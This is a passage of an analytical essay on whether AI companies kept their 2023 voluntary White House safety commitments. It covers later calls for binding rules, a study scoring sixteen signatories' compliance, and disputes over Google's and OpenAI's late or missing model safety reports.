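Three years after the commitments, federal testing of new models again depended on companies' consent. Some people still hoped to start with voluntary measures and make them binding later. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body to test frontier models. Faegre Drinker reports that testing would be voluntary at first but might eventually become a condition of release in the United States.

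None of this proves Marcus's opposite suspicion, that voluntary promises delay legislation. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility (Saunders, 2026, *Mike Johnson Told the AI Companies to Regulate Themselves*). That is the attitude Marcus feared lawmakers would adopt. But Johnson's stated reasons were corporate responsibility and competition with China, and there is no sign that the 2023 commitments influenced him.

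### A signatory asks for binding rules

Amodei's 2026 essays are the clearest case of a signatory's leader deciding that voluntary measures are not enough. In June he proposed mandatory testing of the most powerful models by qualified outsiders for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block a model's release if the risks were unacceptable. Marcus asked for a similar approval process in 2023, but he wanted examiners to consider a much wider range of harms.

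In November Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI can be used to improve itself, and measures to slow development at the frontier. Anthropic had begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily. Amodei attributes his change of position to evidence of AI's power, above all the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so the change does not show that the commitments worked as a bridge.

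The proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". In October, Sacks had already objected to Anthropic's draft bill, which would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier model. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

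Karpf (2026), who wanted stricter government oversight, also raised the charge of self-interest in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He was responding to an earlier essay in which Amodei had committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf argued that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expected that evaluators who depended on an AI company's goodwill, and earned far less than its staff, would end up applying for jobs there. He accepted that Amodei was sincere, but thought all of the proposals happened to benefit Anthropic. In his November plan, Amodei partly answers Karpf by asking for embedded evaluators to be required by law, but this doesn't remove the suspicion that a leading company is helping to write its own rules.

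Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written after the November elections, Londono (2026), who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, saw an appetite for heavy regulation among the new members. But he noted that a president who preferred a light touch could veto any bill, and he welcomed this as a chance for milder rules.

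## Have the companies kept their promises?

### The first anniversary

For *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (MIT Technology Review, 2024), Heikkila asked the seven July signatories what they had done about each commitment, and all except Inflection answered. Wang and colleagues, who compared the survey with their own later results, report that it found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence that companies had shared information, rewarded outsiders for reporting flaws, or published much about their models.

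The survey relied heavily on short answers that companies wrote about themselves, though Heikkila also asked outside researchers to comment, including Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan. According to Hindi (2024), in *Hickok*, she saw some good practices but thought the companies were "nowhere near" developing safe and trustworthy AI, and she wanted the United States to regulate them.

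Another anniversary assessment, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, gives more detail on where compliance was weak. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, thought most of them technically met most of the commitments. But Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bug bounty programmes that excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which is one of the five areas the red-teaming commitment names. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which one could consider a precursor to self-copying.

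OpenAI reportedly squeezed its internal tests of GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024, into a single week. A whistleblower told the Washington Post that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. But it is hard to call this a broken promise, because the commitments set no minimum amount of testing.

### Scoring the sixteen signatories

Wang and colleagues tried to measure compliance more systematically by splitting the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the White House text, and scoring all sixteen signatories on each. A company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company largely controlled its own score. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's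 flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Microsoft's Phi-4.

Two of the four researchers scored every company independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and all four settled the rest by discussion. Companies earned a point in about half of the final scores, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The scoring therefore involved a lot of judgement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' ambiguous wording.

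The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven July signatories scored as follows, with their results on three of the commitments:

| Company | Points out of 30 | Overall | Red-teaming | Model-weight security | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% | 100% | 67% | 71% |
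| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Google | 23 | 76.7% | 67% | 33% | 86% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73.3% | 33% | 67% | 71% |
| Amazon | 20 | 66.7% | 33% | 33% | 86% |
| Meta | 20 | 66.7% | 67% | 0% | 71% |
| Inflection | 11 | 36.7% | 0% | 0% | 43% |

OpenAI's score is 25 divided by 30. It missed these five points:

- **Detecting insider threats.** The researchers found no evidence of a programme.
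- **Reporting limitations.** OpenAI's safety report on o1 discussed several safety challenges but did not describe the model's limitations comprehensively.
- **Reporting appropriate uses.** OpenAI's policies listed only prohibited uses.
- **Empowering trust and safety teams.** OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee, but the documents did not mention a trust and safety team.
- **Helping citizens understand AI.** OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI literacy, which the researchers thought covered AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations or impact. No company earned this point.

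Some of these were close calls. Google got the point for reporting limitations because of a short section at the end of its Gemini report. Amazon got no point for external red-teaming because the researchers found no evidence of it, yet elsewhere in the same table they note that Amazon reports using it. Single points separate the top four companies, so their order doesn't mean much. The gap between them and Inflection is far too big to be explained by close calls.

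The July signatories averaged 69.0% and the September ones 44.6%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for everyone else. The two comparisons are nearly the same because the Forum's six members are all the July signatories except Inflection. Inflection signed in July but scored like the September companies, which suggests that signing early did little by itself. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' business practices already fit the commitments better.

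Forum membership also raises a company's score directly, because the researchers counted it as evidence for two indicators, sharing information with other companies and sharing information about risks. Those indicators account for about 5 percentage points of the 34-point gap between members and non-members.

### Model weights, bug bounties and watermarks

Wang and colleagues give two averages for model-weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference comes from Palantir, which the researchers gave all three points by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. The higher average includes those points, but they also write that eleven companies, including Palantir, scored zero and that none got full marks. Counting Palantir as zero gives the 17% average. The lower figure is more informative because a company with no frontier model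 to protect shows nothing about how well the industry protects its models.

The study's text also lists Palantir and Scale AI at 36.7% overall, but its table of individual scores lists Palantir at 47% and Scale AI at 40%. The reported group averages match the table. Adobe's 36.7% is correct, at 11 points out of 30. These discrepancies change the overall average by less than one percentage point. The conference version by Wang and colleagues reports an average of 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results section.

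Anthropic was the only company that disclosed a programme against insider threats to its models. OpenAI and Microsoft described secure environments and access controls. Meta said it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it was doing so. Wang and colleagues accept that publishing every security measure would help thieves. But at least one developer had met each of the three indicators publicly, so they think the others could disclose more without much risk.

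Companies averaged 34.4% on third-party reporting, and eight scored zero. The scoring here is stricter than the promise, which let companies either set up new bounties or add AI to an existing programme. The researchers made each option a separate indicator, so Google got half marks for doing only the second, although the promise required nothing more. If either option is enough, eight of the sixteen companies kept this promise, including all seven July signatories. This fits Stein-Perlman's view that companies could comply with a programme that excluded many of the most important problems.

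Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to their models before and after release. Wang and colleagues did not count selling AI to the government or testifying to Congress. All sixteen companies earned the point for joining a forum, because all belonged to a consortium run by the same institute. But the researchers found no sign that members used the consortium to share sensitive information about risks, so joining it was an easy way to keep the most definite part of the promise.

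The watermarking average of 92.2% is misleadingly high. Half of the companies had no flagship model that produced sound or images, and the researchers gave them full marks by default. Among the eight with such models, the average was about 84%, still the best result for any commitment. Six of those eight help run the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which sets a technical standard for recording where content came from. Apple scored zero because it hadn't shown that it labeled AI images, though it had announced plans to. Without the four watermarking indicators, the average across all companies falls from 53% to 47%.

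### Why a zero may not be a broken promise

Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, so a company that scored zero may have done nothing, or it may have done the work without telling the public. It is easy to understand why a company would stay silent about how it secures its model weights. Silence about red-teaming is harder to excuse because the White House text required companies to disclose their procedures.

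A company can also score zero because the promise didn't apply to its model. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model whether or not the commitments clearly covered it. Microsoft's Phi-4 is a small model, and it is debatable whether it was more powerful overall than every model on the market in July 2023. If it wasn't, Microsoft had no duty under the July text to red-team it or publish a report on it.

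These uncertainties strongly support Marcus's complaint about transparency. More than a year after the announcement, four researchers went through hundreds of documents and still couldn't tell whether most signatories protected their model weights. There is less support for his complaint about missing penalties, because a low score doesn't establish that a company broke its promise, let alone that it did so because nobody would punish it.

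Scores can be too generous as well. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, and its rushed tests of GPT-4o could not count against it because the evidence came from the press. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child safety groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They also gave OpenAI full marks for its bug bounties, but Transformer reported that the programme excluded problems with the models themselves. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 document, so a later change to the programme probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

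Some companies also claimed credit that the researchers did not give them. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. Wang and colleagues counted that as public reporting and required companies to share information that was not already public. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty programme but had not specified that it covered the company's AI systems.

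Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. Every signatory reported its models' capabilities, which is also a good way to advertise them. Anthropic might have red-teamed its models just as thoroughly if it had never gone to the White House. The scores therefore can't establish either that voluntary promises work without penalties or that penalties would have helped. Testing Marcus's claim about penalties would require comparing similar companies under voluntary and binding rules, or at least the same companies before and after a law.

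The missing comparison also matters for his transparency complaint, because outsiders would need good records from before and after July 2023 to see what changed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, listing what they did about each one and stating whether they changed their behaviour. They also want future commitments to specify what counts as success and to fit each company's role. They think the White House's 2024 commitments against sexual abuse imagery already did some of this, for example by giving Meta and Microsoft different duties.

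### Late and missing safety reports

The study gave Google 86% for public reporting, but its cut-off came three months before the best-known dispute over compliance. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it advertised as leading common benchmarks. The release did not include a model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called this a breach of the July 2023 commitment to publish reports on significant new models. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, thought the commitment almost certainly covered the model.

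Google gave more than one explanation for releasing the model without a report. On 2 April a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was "experimental", according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns against the company's approach. Google published a short model card three weeks after the release. An AI governance expert quoted in Fortune called it "meager" and "worrisome". Google published a longer report in late June.

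Calling the model experimental is a weak defence, since anyone could use it for free and the commitment covers significant public releases. Google has a better argument, which is that the commitment sets no deadline for a report. On that reading, Google was late but kept its promise. But a company could then wait to publish its safety tests until millions of people had used the model, or until a newer model had replaced it, which would defeat much of the purpose. The commitments didn't appoint anyone to decide which reading was right.

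In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Their letter concerned separate promises Google made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, but it addressed the same gap. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested Gemini 2.5. When Nolan and Kahn asked in April whether the institute had tested the model, Google did not answer. Public pressure may have helped to get this information out, which took five months.

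Other signatories had similar trouble. OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing its safety report. Researchers criticized Meta's report on its Llama 4 model as too short. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Nolan and Kahn that such failures were "particularly disappointing" because the same companies had promised these reports in 2023. He wanted lawmakers to enforce clear transparency requirements if the companies kept falling short.

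OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, another 2025 model. Nolan writes that OpenAI justified this by saying GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because the company's own reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. Whether this broke the July commitments depends on their ambiguous scope clause. If the threshold was fixed in July 2023, GPT-4.1 was presumably covered, since it was a stronger successor to GPT-4, but if the threshold rises as models improve, the commitments didn't require a report. OpenAI could choose the reading that suited it without having to defend it to anyone.

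### Anthropic's list of promises

Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for a web page that matched its practices to each of its voluntary commitments, and thought every major AI company could do the same. But Anthropic removed the 2023 commitments from the page in early March 2025, as the watchdog group The Midas Project noticed. The deleted pledges included sharing information about AI risks and researching bias and discrimination, according to All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company still intended to honour its commitments (*Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website*, People of Color in Tech, 2025).

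Deleting a promise from a website makes it harder to check, though it doesn't break the promise. As of July 2026, Anthropic still labels its practices with related commitments, such as the Seoul promises and a code of conduct from the G7 group of wealthy democracies. It doesn't label any of them with the July 2023 commitments, so readers have to match the practices to those promises themselves.

Many of Anthropic's practices match its 2023 commitments. The company says it reports on each new model family, uses outside testers and runs bug bounties. It also publishes reports on the overall risks of its systems every three to six months, which is more than it promised in 2023. On watermarking, Anthropic had earned full marks by default because its models produced no sound or images. Claude can now speak, and Anthropic says it is exploring watermarking and preparing to meet legal deadlines.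 This is probably not a breach, since the 2023 text exempts an AI assistant's default voice.

Anthropic also has a separate safety framework for complying with California's SB 53 and other regulations. Its older safety policy remains voluntary and can go beyond what the law requires. As the law requires more of this work, it will be even harder to tell how much of it the companies do because of their 2023 promises.
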